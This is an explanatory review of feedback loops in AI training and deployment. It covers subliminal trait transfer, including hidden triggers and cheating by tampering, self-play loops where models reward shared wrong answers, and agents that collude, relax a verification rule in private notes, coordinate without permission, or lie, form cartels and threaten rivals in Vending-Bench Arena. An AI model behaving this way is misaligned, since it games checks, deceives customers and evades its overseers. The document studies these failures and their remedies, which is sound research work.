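All these models pass on visible content, such as heights or answers. In 2025 Cloud and colleagues reported that a model can also pass on a trait through data that appear unrelated to it, which they called subliminal learning. Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026) describe the procedure in *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*. Researchers instruct a teacher model to love owls, then have it continue short lists of numbers. They discard any answer containing anything other than numbers and train a student, a fresh copy of the same model without the instruction, on the remaining lists. When asked for its favourite animal, the student then often names the owl.

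In the original experiments this worked when teacher and student came from the same base model and failed when they did not. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, summarise the explanation that Cloud and colleagues gave, of which a simplified version runs as follows. Teacher and student both start from parameters θ₀, and the teacher has moved to θ₀ + d, where the small change d contains the love of owls. On an input x, the teacher's output differs from the student's by about J(x)d, where the matrix J(x) describes how the outputs respond to the parameters. A small training step of size η towards the teacher's output moves the student's parameters by

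ηJ(x)ᵀJ(x)d.

The inner product of this movement and d is η times the squared length of J(x)d, which cannot be negative. So the student moves at least partly in the teacher's direction, or at worst perpendicular to it, whatever x is about. The argument does not hold for a student with different starting parameters, because its J(x) is different.

Tang and colleagues tested how much of the starting point a teacher and student must share. They used small models whose training history is public. They measured how much more probable the target animal was for a student than for a control student trained on numbers from an unbiased teacher.

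| Teacher and student | Runs that beat every control | Median gain in those runs (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Same starting weights, different order of training data | 47% | 6.0 |
| Different starting weights, same order | 16% | 1.9 |
| Both different | 19% | 0.8 |
| Different size | 18% | 1.9 |
| Different architecture | 14% | 2.5 |

The first four rows are for Pythia models with 160 million parameters. A shared starting point is therefore not necessary, but the effect is usually faint without one. The strongest transfers between different Pythia models often came after so much training that the students' general language ability had declined. When students learned from the teacher's probabilities for every possible next word, which carry far more information than a list of numbers, the preference passed between different models in 26 of 30 pairs.

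*Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) proposes a mechanism for subliminal learning. An instruction to love owls shifts the teacher's internal activity in a particular direction, and the student learns to reproduce that shift. Traits that researchers could not produce by adding such a shift directly, like a love of raccoons or frogs, also did not transfer to the student. Part of the direction is specific to each model, which would explain why transfer between different models is weaker.

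The effect also depends on how the student is trained. Feng and colleagues trained students on 25,800 number lists from a teacher with a preference for cats. A student whose weights could all change freely named the cat 3 per cent of the time. A student with a low-rank adapter, which limits training to very few directions of change, named it 87 per cent of the time. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) had concluded that such adapters cause the whole effect. Feng and colleagues disagree, because the unrestricted student also picked up the preference strongly when trained on 500,000 lists. They also found that penalties for moving away from the original model strengthened the transfer. Such a penalty had kept the English well formed in the game with cartoon scenes, so a safeguard against one kind of drift can encourage another.

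*Beyond Owls* (Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues, 2026) showed that teacher models can pass on more worrying traits than a harmless affection for cats. One teacher answered in French whenever a prompt contained a female name. Its student, trained only on numbers, answered in French to 23.5 per cent of such prompts and to none with male names. Another teacher cheated at computer chess by tampering with the game. Its students tried to cheat in 58.3 per cent of games, compared with 10.9 per cent for the untrained model. In every experiment the student showed the trait less strongly than its teacher, and some traits transferred well only when the student had access to the teacher's probabilities.

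The teacher in these experiments does not learn from the student, so the loop gain is zero and this is not yet coupled learning. Xie and Hu note that subliminal learning concerns a single round of training, and they suggest testing whether traits survive several. If models with a common ancestor kept training on each other's text, a trait could in principle pass between them repeatedly without any filter detecting it.

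### Models in use

The conditions for this kind of drift exist on the web. In a 2025 count of 900,000 English-language pages by the marketing firm Ahrefs, cited by ITPro, about 2.5 per cent were purely AI-written and 71.7 per cent mixed human and AI text. Vu and colleagues found that the training sets of early large models overlapped heavily and that developers reused old data when they updated a model. Since about 2023, companies have mostly stopped listing their sources, though Microsoft states that it used text written by language models to train Phi-3.

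Public evidence suggests that companies keep their old data, add new human text and filter the result, rather than training models on each other's output alone. By the arithmetic above, this should keep the error bounded, provided that the synthetic data comes from models that are also trained on real data. Filtering out all AI-written text is difficult. Vu and colleagues point out that watermarks are hard to detect reliably and easy to remove, and that a developer can recognise a competitor's watermark only if the competitor shares the key.

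Homogenisation looks more plausible than collapse. Vu and colleagues mention a study by Wenger and Kenett that found that many language models produce similar creative writing. Training on each other's outputs from the web could cause this, but so could the large share of training data the models had in common from the beginning.

The best evidence on subliminal learning in commercial systems comes from experiments. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* notes that Cloud and colleagues reliably found the effect in GPT-4o and the GPT-4.1 models, using OpenAI's fine-tuning service for customers. Each student model in those experiments trained on the output of a single teacher. A company that mixes data from many sources would dilute the signal, but companies often train new models on text from their own earlier ones, and the effect is strongest between related models.

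The clearest public case of a habit spreading through a company's training began with GPT-5.1, when OpenAI's models started mentioning goblins and gremlins for no good reason. The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious but it points to a deeper problem in AI training* reports that mentions of "goblin" rose by 175 per cent. OpenAI traced the habit to an optional "Nerdy" personality, for which a reward signal had accidentally favoured metaphors about such creatures. That personality produced 2.5 per cent of responses but 66.7 per cent of the goblin mentions. The reward was a bad proxy, and the reuse of outputs in training created a feedback loop that spread the habit to other modes. Because this happened within one company's family of models, the case is limited evidence about exchange between rivals, but it does show how long such a loop can run before anyone finds it. According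 to OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026), the company withdrew the personality in March, removed the reward and filtered creature words out of the training data. By then GPT-5.5 was already in training, and goblin mentions increased again in that model although it never had the Nerdy personality.

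## Language models that write and grade each other's training tasks, 2025 to 2026

Developers who train one model on another's text often still rely on people to write the questions. In 2025, several research groups had models write the questions too. A proposer writes tasks, a solver answers them, and both train on the results, so that the tasks get harder as the solver improves. *LongZero* (2026) traces the approach back to AlphaGo Zero, which learned Go without human games. A game of Go can be scored by its rules, but most questions in ordinary language have no comparable way to check an answer, so one of the models has to supply the correct answer as well. An answer treated as correct only because a model gave it is called a pseudo-label.

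### One round of R-Zero

Huang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *R-Zero*, start with two copies of the same language model and no questions or answers from people. One round of training on mathematics goes as follows:

1. The proposer writes questions. The solver, whose weights stay frozen for now, answers each one ten times.
2. The most common of the ten answers becomes the pseudo-label. The share of answers that match it is p̂.
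3. The proposer earns a reward that depends on p̂ and makes five updates.
4. The proposer's weights are now frozen, and it writes 8,000 new questions. The solver again answers each one ten times, and only questions with three to seven matching answers go into its training set.
5. The solver makes 15 updates on these questions, earning 1 for an answer that matches the pseudo-label and 0 for any other.

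The proposer's reward for a question is

r = max(0, 1 − 2|p̂ − ½| − |C|/B),

where B is the number of questions in the batch and |C| is the number in the same cluster of similarly worded questions. Leaving out this penalty for repetition, the reward is 1 if half of the answers match and 0 if they all do.

The formula favours questions at the solver's limit because of how both models learn. The training method compares the outputs in a group and makes those with above-average rewards more likely. If all the solver's answers to a question earn the same reward, none is above average, so the solver learns nothing from that question.

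Suppose the proposer writes a question about the original price of a coat that sells for £80 after a 20 per cent discount. The correct answer is £100, but a common mistake is to add 20 per cent to £80, which gives £96. Of the solver's ten answers, six are £96, three are £100 and one is £64. The pseudo-label is then £96 and p̂ is 0.6, so the proposer's reward is 0.8, less any penalty for repetition. The question passes the filter. During the solver's updates, the reward is 1 for £96 and 0 for £100, so the solver becomes less likely to give the correct answer.

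A question that the solver answers correctly six times out of ten earns the proposer the same reward. Taking more samples would only make the wrong answer, £96, more likely to win the vote. If the solver later answers £96 eight times out of ten, the reward drops to 0.4 and the filter rejects the question. The proposer then has a reason to write different questions, even though the solver still makes the mistake.

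### Rising scores and falling label quality

A solver with four billion parameters improved from 42.6 to 49.1 on average across seven mathematics benchmarks over three rounds, then declined in a fourth. Huang and colleagues also tried using a single model in both roles. They checked how many pseudo-labels were correct by comparing them with answers from Google's Gemini.

| Round | Score, two models | Correct labels, two models | Score, one shared model | Correct labels, one shared model |
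|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 48.1 | 71% | 47.3 | 63% |
| 2 | 48.4 | 56% | 47.0 | 47% |
| 3 | 49.1 | 49% | 45.6 | 33% |
| 4 | 46.5 | 42% | 43.9 | 34% |

With GPT-4o judging a different sample of questions, label accuracy fell from 79 to 63 per cent over the first three rounds. The exact figures are therefore uncertain, but accuracy fell steeply under both judges, probably because harder questions make the majority vote less reliable. VentureBeat reports that Huang acknowledged this as a fundamental problem for models that train themselves. The shared model did worse throughout, perhaps because a model that answers its own questions is overconfident.

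The solver still improved in the third round, when only about half of its labels were correct. A smaller model, with 0.6 billion parameters, started to decline after the first round, even though 71 per cent of its labels were correct. Huang and colleagues conclude that wrong labels alone don't explain the collapse, and they suspect that a loss of diversity also contributes.

### Agreement on the same wrong answer

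The most detailed study of how errors travel around such a loop is the September 2026 audit by Chen and colleagues. It examines the system from *Dr. Zero* (2026), which trains agents to answer questions by searching for evidence and reports results as good as those of strong agents trained with supervision. The proposer reads a document and writes a question with an answer, which serves as the pseudo-label. The solver then makes five attempts at the question. If k of them match the label, the proposer earns

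f(k) = (5 − k)/4 for k from 1 to 4, and 0 if k is 0 or 5.

This formula can reward mistakes. Suppose the proposer has misread a document, and the solver gives the same wrong answer with probability q on each attempt. The proposer's average reward is then 1.25[(1 − q) − (1 − q)⁵]. This is zero if the solver never makes the mistake, about 0.10 if q is 2 per cent, and 0.39 if q is 10 per cent. Training the solver on a wrong label can raise q for later questions about the same document. The proposer then earns more for repeating a mistake that used to earn it almost nothing, because the formula treats the question as suitably difficult.

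Chen and colleagues ran the loop for three rounds with two models, Qwen3.5-4B and Qwen3.5-9B. They saved the documents, labels and solver answers from 129 training steps. Afterwards GPT-6 Astra worked out a reference answer from each document and checked the saved answers against it. The audit had no influence on the training. It produced five measures:

- label accuracy, the share of pseudo-labels that are correct
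- solver accuracy, the share of solver answers that are correct
- agreement, the share of solver answers that match the label
- false agreement, the share that match a label that is wrong
- lost credit, the share that are correct but earn nothing because the label is wrong.

Of these quantities, only agreement is measured inside the loop. It exceeds solver accuracy by false agreement minus lost credit. Random label errors would mostly cause lost credit and make the solver look worse than it is.

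In the first round, false agreement was 0.4 per cent for the smaller model and 0.3 per cent for the larger one, and wrong labels more often led to lost credit than to false agreement. By the third round, false agreement had risen to 6.1 and 8.8 per cent, while lost credit had fallen. The training signal meanwhile improved, although the labels became no more accurate. Chen and colleagues call this co-cheating, but say the term does not imply any intention to coordinate.

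Both the proxy and the coupling contributed to the failure, but true performance did not fall. Three rounds of training raised the larger model's average on seven search benchmarks slightly, from 40.9 to 42.8 per cent. This looks like what El-Mhamdi and Hoang call the weak form of Goodhart's law.

### Two remedies for co-cheating

The first remedy is to check each question before training. The model answers it three times with the document and three times without. If at least two answers agree in each set and the two majority answers match, the system keeps the question and uses that answer as its label. Otherwise it discards the question. This catches unstable answers, but all six answers come from one model and can contain the same error.

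The second remedy, CrossFit, divides the source documents into two halves and trains an extra solver on each. Questions about documents in one half go to the solver trained on the other half, and its answers determine the proposer's reward. Because that solver has never trained on labels from those documents, it cannot have learned the proposer's mistakes about them from the labels. The main solver still trains on every question.

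The table shows the third round for the larger model.

| Training | Agreement | Solver accuracy | False agreement | Search benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original loop | 75.2% | 68.9% | 8.8% | 42.8% |
| Repeated checking | 78.8% | 72.7% | 7.2% | 43.6% |
| CrossFit | 70.9% | 71.2% | 3.7% | 51.2% |
| Both | 73.2% | 75.4% | 1.7% | 51.5% |

The original loop produced higher agreement than CrossFit but scored 8.4 points lower on the benchmarks, so selecting by agreement would favour the worse method. For the smaller model, checking reduced false agreement only from 6.1 to 5.7 per cent, while CrossFit reduced it to 3.0 per cent and raised the benchmark average from 40.0 to 48.8. CrossFit also made the proposer's labels more accurate, from 74 to 85 per cent for the larger model. One reason may be that the proposer gets no reward for a mistake that the scoring solver does not share.

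These runs differ in both the questions they generated and the scoring. To separate the two, Chen and colleagues took 3,000 saved questions with their labels and changed only the solver that scored them.

| Solver that scores the questions | False agreement, smaller model | False agreement, larger model |
|---|---|---|
| The loop's own solver | 5.8% | 7.3% |
| Extra solver, trained on the same documents | 6.4% | 8.7% |
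| Extra solver, trained on all documents | 5.8% | 6.9% |
| Extra solver, questions split at random | 5.0% | 6.2% |
| Extra solver, trained only on other documents | 0.4% | 0.1% |

A second solver's answer was of little use unless that solver had not learned from the same documents. Splitting the questions at random helped only slightly, because questions about one document could end up in both halves. This is good evidence that false agreement came mainly from errors passing through the solver and back.

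Both remedies increased the reserved computing time, checking by about 90 per cent and CrossFit by 72 to 79 per cent. In the replay, however, half as much extra training worked almost as well. CrossFit cannot remove errors that both solvers acquired in pretraining or from overlapping documents. The audit relied on one model's judgement and left about 14 per cent of cases unresolved.

### A gate on the training tasks

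Pu, Weng and colleagues (2026), in *Survive or Collapse*, argue that the choice of training data matters more than the reward. They trained one model, Qwen3-4B, as both proposer and solver. The proposer writes a short Python program with an input, and the solver predicts what the program prints. A gate admits the task to the training pool only if the program runs successfully and gives the same output twice.

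They varied the rewards as well as the gate. A grounded solver earns 1 for predicting the true output. Otherwise, the solver's reward for an answer is the share of its 16 answers that agree with it, whether or not they are correct. The proposer earns 1 minus the solver's accuracy, measured against either the true output or the output the proposer claims. Repeating the experiments in a small artificial language, where every accepted program has exactly one output, helped separate the effects of the loop from the quirks of Python.

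| Proposer's reward uses | Solver's reward uses | Gate | Accuracy, Python | Accuracy, small language |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (untrained model) | | | 14% | 53% |
| True output | True output | On | 71% | 61% |
| True output | Agreement | On | 67% | 63% |
| Claimed output | Agreement | On | 67% | 60% |
| True output | True output | Off | 0.2% | 50% |
| Claimed output | True output | Off | 0.6% | 58% |
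| True output | Agreement | Off | 0.2% | 38% |
| Claimed output | Agreement | Off | 0.7% | 18% |

With the gate on, training was stable under every reward tested. In Python, no reward prevented collapse without it.

The solvers without a gate failed in two ways. Those rewarded for agreement converged on shared answers, whether or not the answers were correct. A solver that answered "0" to every question would earn the full reward. Within about 200 steps, the gap between the Python solvers' reward and their accuracy was close to its maximum of 1. Agreement was a bad proxy for accuracy, and rewarding it also caused collapse in the small language.

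Solvers rewarded for the true output failed only in Python. Without a gate, the proposer filled the pool with programs whose output was unpredictable, such as ones that print a set of words in an order that changes from run to run. The reward was still based on the right criterion, but the proposer had made the data useless, so this failure came from the coupling between proposer and solver. Such programs cannot be written in the small language, and there these solvers stayed near their starting accuracy.

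### How a proposer with the truth can speed collapse

When the gate was off and the Python solver was rewarded for agreement among its answers, the solver collapsed sooner if the proposer was scored against true outputs rather than its own claims. Pu and colleagues call this the Grounded Proposer Paradox. A proposer scored against its own claims can earn reward from confused programs and false claims, while one scored against true outputs writes cleaner programs. According to Pu and colleagues, the solver's 16 answers agree sooner when the question is clean, and the solver needs only agreement to earn its reward.

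The solver never receives the correct answers in this arrangement. If all 16 of its answers are the same and wrong, it gets the full reward for agreement. The proposer also gets its full reward, because the solver's accuracy is zero. Neither model can then increase its reward by changing.

The evidence for the paradox is limited. In Python, one run collapsed sooner than the other, but both ended below 1 per cent. In the small language, the run with the grounded proposer ended at 38 per cent accuracy, compared with 18 per cent for the other. The explanation is also hard to reconcile with the main result, since clean tasks protected the solver when the gate selected them.

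Pu and colleagues also tested imperfect gates, which let through a fixed share of the programs that should have failed. They based the proposer's reward on the claimed output and the solver's reward on agreement.

| Failing programs let through | Accuracy on Python output |
|---|---|
| 0% | 67.4% |
| 5% | 66.8% |
| 20% | 65.1% |
| 40% | 0.4% |

At 5 per cent, accuracy had barely changed, but the gap between the solver's reward and its accuracy on the training tasks had already grown from 0.16 to 0.44. That gap could serve as an early warning where true outputs are available. A broad benchmark average would have been a poor warning, because at 40 per cent it was 32.9, slightly above its starting value of 31.3, even though the skill being trained had almost disappeared.

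### Questions that only look different

The gate does not prevent repetition. R-Zero rewards its proposer for any type of question that divides the solver's answers, so training pushes the proposer towards the few types that do so reliably. The repetition penalty is meant to prevent this, but it compares only the wording of questions in the same batch.

*R-Diverse* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a puzzle about chickens and rabbits that reappears as one about cars and wheels. Suppose a farm has 10 chickens and rabbits with 28 legs in total, and a car park has 10 motorbikes and cars with 28 wheels. Finding the number of each means solving x + y = 10 and 2x + 4y = 28 in both cases. The puzzles share few words, so a measure based on wording counts them as different, but they exercise the same skill.

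During R-Zero's training, the penalty for repetition fell while the questions increasingly repeated the same skills. GPT-4o compared new questions with the most similar ones from earlier rounds and classified 71 per cent of the new questions as duplicates at first and 84 per cent later. By the fifth round, the smaller model's average mathematics score had fallen from a peak of 49.1 to 42.9, about where it started.

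Li and colleagues' remedy translates each question into a short program, with names such as "chickens" replaced by variables, and compares the programs. The proposer receives a penalty if a program resembles others in the current batch or any from earlier rounds. With this penalty, and some old questions mixed back into the solver's training, the same model reached 52.6 after five rounds. Leaving out the memory of earlier rounds lowered the score by 3.0 points, and going back to comparing the wording lowered it by 2.1. The penalty is itself a proxy that the proposer might learn to exploit, so GPT-4o's separate count, which fell from 59 to 53 per cent, is useful evidence.

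Dineen, RRV and colleagues (2026), in *Vocabulary Dropout for Curriculum Diversity in LLM Co-Evolution*, found that most of the loss of diversity happens between the first and second rounds. The number of distinct question types stopped growing early, and the questions became too easy to be useful. Self-BLEU, which measures how many word sequences the questions share, stayed flat throughout and did not reflect either change.

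The method blocks a new random 15 or 25 per cent of the proposer's vocabulary for every batch, so the proposer cannot rely on fixed phrases. The eight-billion-parameter solver averaged 43.8 on six mathematics benchmarks with 25 per cent blocked, compared with 39.4 under ordinary R-Zero and 38.9 before training. For the four-billion-parameter solver, blocking 15 per cent raised the average by 1.0, but blocking 25 per cent lowered it by 1.8.

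Blocking random words might have made the questions strange rather than varied. To test this, Dineen and colleagues kept only questions whose answers a separate model had confirmed, and trained a fresh solver on each proposer's set. The solver trained on the restricted proposer's questions averaged 41.3, compared with 38.2 for the one trained on the ordinary proposer's. However, blocking does not fix the labels. With or without it, the share of the proposer's answers that were correct fell from 56–81 per cent in the first round to 32–39 per cent in the last.

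### A few thousand human examples

*Guided Self-Evolving LLMs with Minimal Human Supervision* (Yu, Liang and colleagues, 2025) keeps the R-Zero loop but adds some outside data, a step that also limited errors in models trained on each other's text. The outside data is 1 or 5 per cent of a collection of 232,000 questions (about 2,300 or 11,600 examples). The proposer sees up to five of these examples whenever it writes a question, and the solver trains on the outside examples alongside the generated questions.

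| Training | Average, 4 billion parameters | Average, 8 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41.9 | 49.9 |
| R-Zero | 48.2 | 53.7 |
| With 1% of the human examples | 49.9 | 55.1 |
| With 5% of the human examples | 50.7 | 56.7 |
| General-Reasoner, trained on the whole collection | 54.3 | 56.0 |

The larger model, trained with 5% of the human data, matched the model trained on all of it. The smaller model closed less than half of the gap between R-Zero and General-Reasoner.

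The experiment also showed that a diversity measure based on counting words can rise just because the questions get longer. In ordinary R-Zero, a measure of how many different word pairs the questions contain fell from 35 to below 20 in the first 50 steps, then recovered. Yu and colleagues conclude that most of the recovery came from the questions getting much longer. A 200-word question can contain 199 different word pairs, while a 20-word question can contain only 19. With human examples, both length and diversity stayed steady.

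Human data can also be added after the loop has run. Huang and colleagues trained the smaller model on labelled mathematics problems after R-Zero, and it scored 2.35 points higher than with the labelled problems alone. Mixing the two from the start helped less. A loop that eventually collapses can therefore still be useful if it is stopped before then.

### Self-play with code and games

Self-play works best when something other than a model determines what is correct. *Absolute Zero* (2025) describes a model that writes and solves its own coding tasks, with answers checked by running code. The model did well on coding and mathematics without outside training data. *MM-Zero* (2026) extends the idea to images. A proposer describes a picture and writes questions about it, a coder writes a program that draws the picture, and a solver answers the questions. The trained models improved on many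 benchmarks, although the researchers supplied no images.

Games provide a similar check. Li and colleagues report that SPIRAL, which trains language models on competitive games, raised a model's average mathematics score from 42.6 to 47.0. Dineen and colleagues point out that the rules of a game also restrict the players. A Go player has to play well to make a position difficult, and can't resort to ambiguity as a proposer can when writing a question.

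However, an outside check does not guarantee the best results. In the same comparison, Absolute Zero scored 46.4, while R-Zero scored 49.1 using only majority votes. The comparison favours R-Zero, which practised mathematics while the others practised code and games. Yu and colleagues say that Absolute Zero also often stops improving early. Running a program shows whether an answer is correct but does not ensure that the next task teaches anything new.

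### Fixing the reward or filtering the data

Pu and colleagues criticise other researchers for treating collapse as a problem of reward design, for example by penalising overconfident answers. Their results suggest that filtering matters more than the reward, because the gate worked with every reward they tried, and in Python training failed without it whichever reward they used. Chen and colleagues found nearly the opposite. Changing the source of the proposer's reward reduced the larger model's false agreement by 5.1 points, whereas their filter, the repeated checking, reduced it by 1.6.

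Pu and colleagues' gate runs the program, so it uses a result that neither role controls. The repeated check only collects six more judgments from the model under training, which often cannot detect its own faults, and the check cannot remove the faults that the model misses. A strict gate is therefore the natural starting point for tasks that code can check. For questions about documents, the better evidence supports scoring by a solver with a different training history. None of these studies tried both methods on the same tasks.

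Studies disagree about whether penalties in the reward can keep questions diverse. Dineen and colleagues argue that they are not enough, because R-Zero's questions became repetitive even though its reward included one. Li and colleagues kept the penalty but changed what it measured, and got a lasting improvement. The failure of one penalty is therefore weak evidence against reward design in general.

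A strict gate can also leave the solver without enough new tasks. Late in Pu and colleagues' training, fewer than 1 per cent of the proposer's tasks entered the pool, and the solver stopped improving once it had used up the stored ones. In one run, they loosened the gate after 150 strict steps to let through 5 per cent of failing programs. By step 450, accuracy was 42 per cent, compared with 67 per cent under the strict gate. They suggest occasionally adding tasks from outside the loop, as Yu and colleagues did with human examples.

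## Agents that influence one another in use, 2024 to 2026

The loop between a proposer and a solver ends when training stops. Developers then deploy the models, often in teams, and the models can keep changing one another's behaviour even though their weights are fixed.

### Weights, context and memory

A language-model agent's output depends on its weights θ and its context c, the text it reads before answering. The context includes the agent's instructions, messages from other agents, notes on earlier tasks and any shared files it opens. When agent 1 sends a message to agent 2, c₂ changes and agent 2 may act differently. The result of that action can then enter c₁. This loop has the same structure as coupled learning, with contexts in place of parameters.

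Only a change to a model's weights counts as training. A habit that exists only in the context disappears when the context is deleted, although an agent that starts afresh may pick it up again from old notes or shared files. Deleting the context does not remove a habit in the weights, which is present in every copy of the model.

Records of what agents did can enter the training data of later models, so a habit that agents picked up from their context could be trained into those models' weights. In 2026 OpenAI and the UK AI Security Institute each disclosed that agents meant to work separately had coordinated without permission during tests. Anderson (2026), in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, expects accounts of the OpenAI case to appear in future training data. Anderson does not predict a large effect, but thinks repeated incidents could strengthen the tendency to coordinate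 from one generation of models to the next.

### Tools, collusion and bargaining

Han, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Tipping Process*, tested whether experience in an agent's context can undo what it learned in training. In their first test, a single agent solved mathematics problems either directly, with a penalty of 0.2, or with a coding tool, with a penalty of 0.7. A correct answer earned a reward of 1.2 on an easy problem and 5 on a hard one. Using the tool therefore increases the agent's expected net reward only if it raises the chance of a correct answer by more than 42 percentage points on an easy problem, or more than 10 on a hard one.

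The agents solved up to five easy problems, kept the results in their context, and then faced hard ones. Two of the four models had extra training in using the tool. One learned from pairs of better and worse answers (DPO), and the other from rewards based on comparing several answers to the same problem (GRPO).

| Model | Tool use, no easy problems first | Tool use, after five | Accuracy, no easy problems first | Accuracy, after five |
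|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 58.6% | 47.1% | 32.5% | 25.5% |
| Qwen3-4B | 45.2% | 24.8% | 54.8% | 50.3% |
| Qwen3-4B with DPO | 59.2% | 28.7% | 62.4% | 49.0% |
| Qwen3-4B with GRPO | 57.3% | 17.2% | 59.2% | 45.2% |

Han and colleagues describe this drift as self-interested, but it lowered the agents' own reward. On each hard problem, the GRPO model avoided about 0.20 in penalties but lost about 0.70 in rewards, because it had learned a behavior that suited easy problems and applied it to hard ones. Accuracy fluctuated, so its decline is less certain than the fall in tool use. Each agent drifted without interacting with another.

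In the second test, eight copies of a model played a game in which each could collude or abstain. Colluding multiplied an agent's capital by 1.2 if at least t agents colluded, and by 0.8 if fewer did. Abstainers kept what they had. After each of three rounds, every agent saw what all the others had done and earned.

Let s be the chance that enough of the others collude. Colluding multiplies an agent's capital by 0.8 + 0.4s on average, which is more than 1 if s is above ½. If each of the seven others colludes independently with the same probability, one can work out how high that probability must be for s to exceed ½.

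| Colluders needed | Colluding pays if each of the others colludes with a probability above | Collusion over three rounds |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 9% | Rose |
| 4 | 36% | Rose |
| 6 | 64% | Fell |
| 8 | 91% | Fell |

When four colluders were needed, 76.8 per cent of the untrained agents colluded at the start. Training against collusion reduced this to 57.1 per cent with DPO and 35.7 per cent with GRPO. The GRPO agents therefore began almost exactly at the tipping point, where chance in the first round can decide the outcome. In one game, five of the eight agents colluded in the first round, seven in the second and all eight in the third. Two agents that had not colluded at first referred to the five colluders when they started colluding.

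The agents influence one another because each agent's choice enters the record from which all the others learn. The designers did not want the agents to collude, but the game rewarded collusion, so the reward was also a bad proxy for what they wanted. It is unclear how much of the spread of collusion was due to imitation, because the agents saw their own earnings as well as everyone else's.

Training held up better in a bargaining game, where one group of agents had to push a shared value up and the other had to push it down. Untrained Qwen agents and GPT-4.1-mini increasingly failed to push in their assigned direction over six rounds, especially when seven agents faced one. Qwen agents trained with DPO kept a low failure rate throughout. Leaving the value unchanged also counted as a failure, so some of the drift may have been ordinary compromise.

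### Why a reviewer stops asking for evidence

*PROVE* (Luo, Fu and colleagues, 2026) studies a game by Shi and colleagues in which an agent gains by breaking the rule whatever the other agent does, unlike in the collusion game, where it gains only if others break the rule too. Two agents work together for ten episodes. In every episode, each agent solves its own task and then reviews the other's work. The rule allows an agent to accept that work only after receiving the complete log of how the other agent did it. A log usually has 3,000 to 17,000 characters, but the agents can send each other only about 1,000, so the rule always requires them to reject the work.

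The feedback depends on whether the work was correct, not on whether the reviewer had seen the log. A verdict earns 10 if it matches the truth and nothing otherwise. If the other agent's work is correct with probability p, the average rewards are

accept without evidence: 10p, and reject: 10(1 − p).

Accepting earns more on average than rejecting whenever p is above ½. In this game p was about 0.87, so a blind acceptance earned 8.7 on average and a rejection earned 1.3. Over ten episodes, an agent that followed the rule would earn about 13 from its verdicts, and one that accepted everything would earn about 87. The incentive to accept blindly grows as the agents get better at their tasks.

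An obvious repair is to penalise the acceptance of bad work. Suppose a correct verdict earns 1, a wrong rejection loses 1, and a wrong acceptance loses 1 + λ. Accepting blindly then earns p − (1 − p)(1 + λ) on average and rejecting earns 1 − 2p, so accepting still pays more if

λ < (4p − 2)/(1 − p).

The penalty λ must exceed about 11 when p is 0.87, 36 when p is 0.95 and 196 when p is 0.99. A designer would have to keep raising λ as the agents improved.

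With the original feedback, no Qwen3.6-27B agent accepted without the log in the first episode, but every agent had done so by the sixth. Both agents accepted without evidence, which Shi and colleagues call collusion, in 65.0 per cent of all episodes. With nine other models, the collusion rate on the same tasks ranged from 14 to 85 per cent.

The agents drifted through private notes they wrote after each episode. In Shi and colleagues' records, 98 of 100 Qwen3.6 agents wrote a note relaxing the rule before they first accepted something without evidence. In Luo and colleagues' example, one agent wrote that it should not automatically reject work when the log was missing.

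### Changing the weights to resist the context

To fix this, Luo and colleagues change the reward during training. An agent that judges without the log earns 0 for rejecting and loses 1 for accepting, whether or not the work was correct. With the log, it earns 1 for a correct verdict and loses 1 for a wrong one. Rejecting without the log is now better than accepting without it for every value of p, and an agent that can obtain the log gains by using it.

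The method also divides credit among the agent's actions. It gives a private note the reward of the next verdict, and it gives each step in solving a task a reward for the agent's own answer. Without the reward for the agent's own answer, task success had fallen to 80.8 per cent after four updates, compared with 86.7 per cent with it.

After twelve updates on 192 interactions of six episodes each, collusion over ten episodes fell from 65.0 to 1.0 per cent. Task success went from 87.0 to 86.5 per cent. The agents received the same feedback in the game as before, but reacted to it differently.

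| Step | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Feedback marks a rejection without the log as wrong | 91% | 86% |
| The agent then writes a note relaxing the rule | 78% | 32% |
| After such a note, it accepts without the log next time | 72% | 9% |
| After a rewarded acceptance without the log, it accepts again | 98% | 44% |

When the agents could send complete logs, the trained model accepted 92.3 per cent of the work whose log had arrived, so it had not simply learned to reject work. In a third of its verdicts under this condition, it still accepted correct work without the complete log, down from nearly half. The test covered only ten task sequences, all of the same types as in training, so it is weak evidence of how the model would behave over hundreds of episodes or on unfamiliar work.

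Luo and colleagues also paired a trained agent with an untrained one, which helps to show how much the agents influence each other.

| Reviewer | Other agent | Verdicts that accept without the log |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | Untrained | 72.5% |
| Untrained | Trained | 69.0% |
| Trained | Untrained | 8.5% |
| Trained | Trained | 5.5% |

The untrained agent drifted almost as much when its partner kept rejecting, so most of this collusion is two agents separately learning the same lesson from the same feedback. The loop gain between their habits appears small, but the 3.5-point difference is uncertain, with a 95 per cent interval from a fall of 13.5 points to a rise of 5.5. The main fault is in the feedback, which is a bad proxy for careful checking and would mislead a single reviewer too.

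### Vending machines in competition

Vending-Bench, a simulation by the company Andon Labs, gives a model $500 and a year to run a vending machine business. In Vending-Bench Arena, several models run competing machines at the same location. According to the notes in *Andon Labs*, the agents were told that all but the most profitable would be shut down after a year.

The AI company Anthropic traced part of its Claude models' misconduct in such tests to their training. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8, the previous model, Opus 4.7, had trained in business skills and in resisting adversarial agents. Anthropic found this training had inadvertently contributed to misaligned behaviour, including dishonesty, and removed it for Opus 4.8. The new model did not repeat the misconduct in Vending-Bench, but it fell for scams more easily and negotiated worse deals.

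| Model | Final balance, maximum effort | Final balance, high effort |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | $10,937 | $7,971 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | $2,992 | $5,787 |

The change in training does not explain the whole drop. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* suggests that at maximum effort the model wrote so much reasoning that it had to condense its memory more than twice as often, and forgot more.

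The system card discusses the version of the test without rival models. Anderson links the same training to the Arena, where Claude had lied, formed illegal cartels, threatened rivals and refused refunds. Measuring success by final profit does not penalize this misconduct, so the proxy partly explains it. However, misconduct was not necessary for a high score. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 earned more than Opus 4.7 in the Arena and refunded its customers, though it took part in price cartels.

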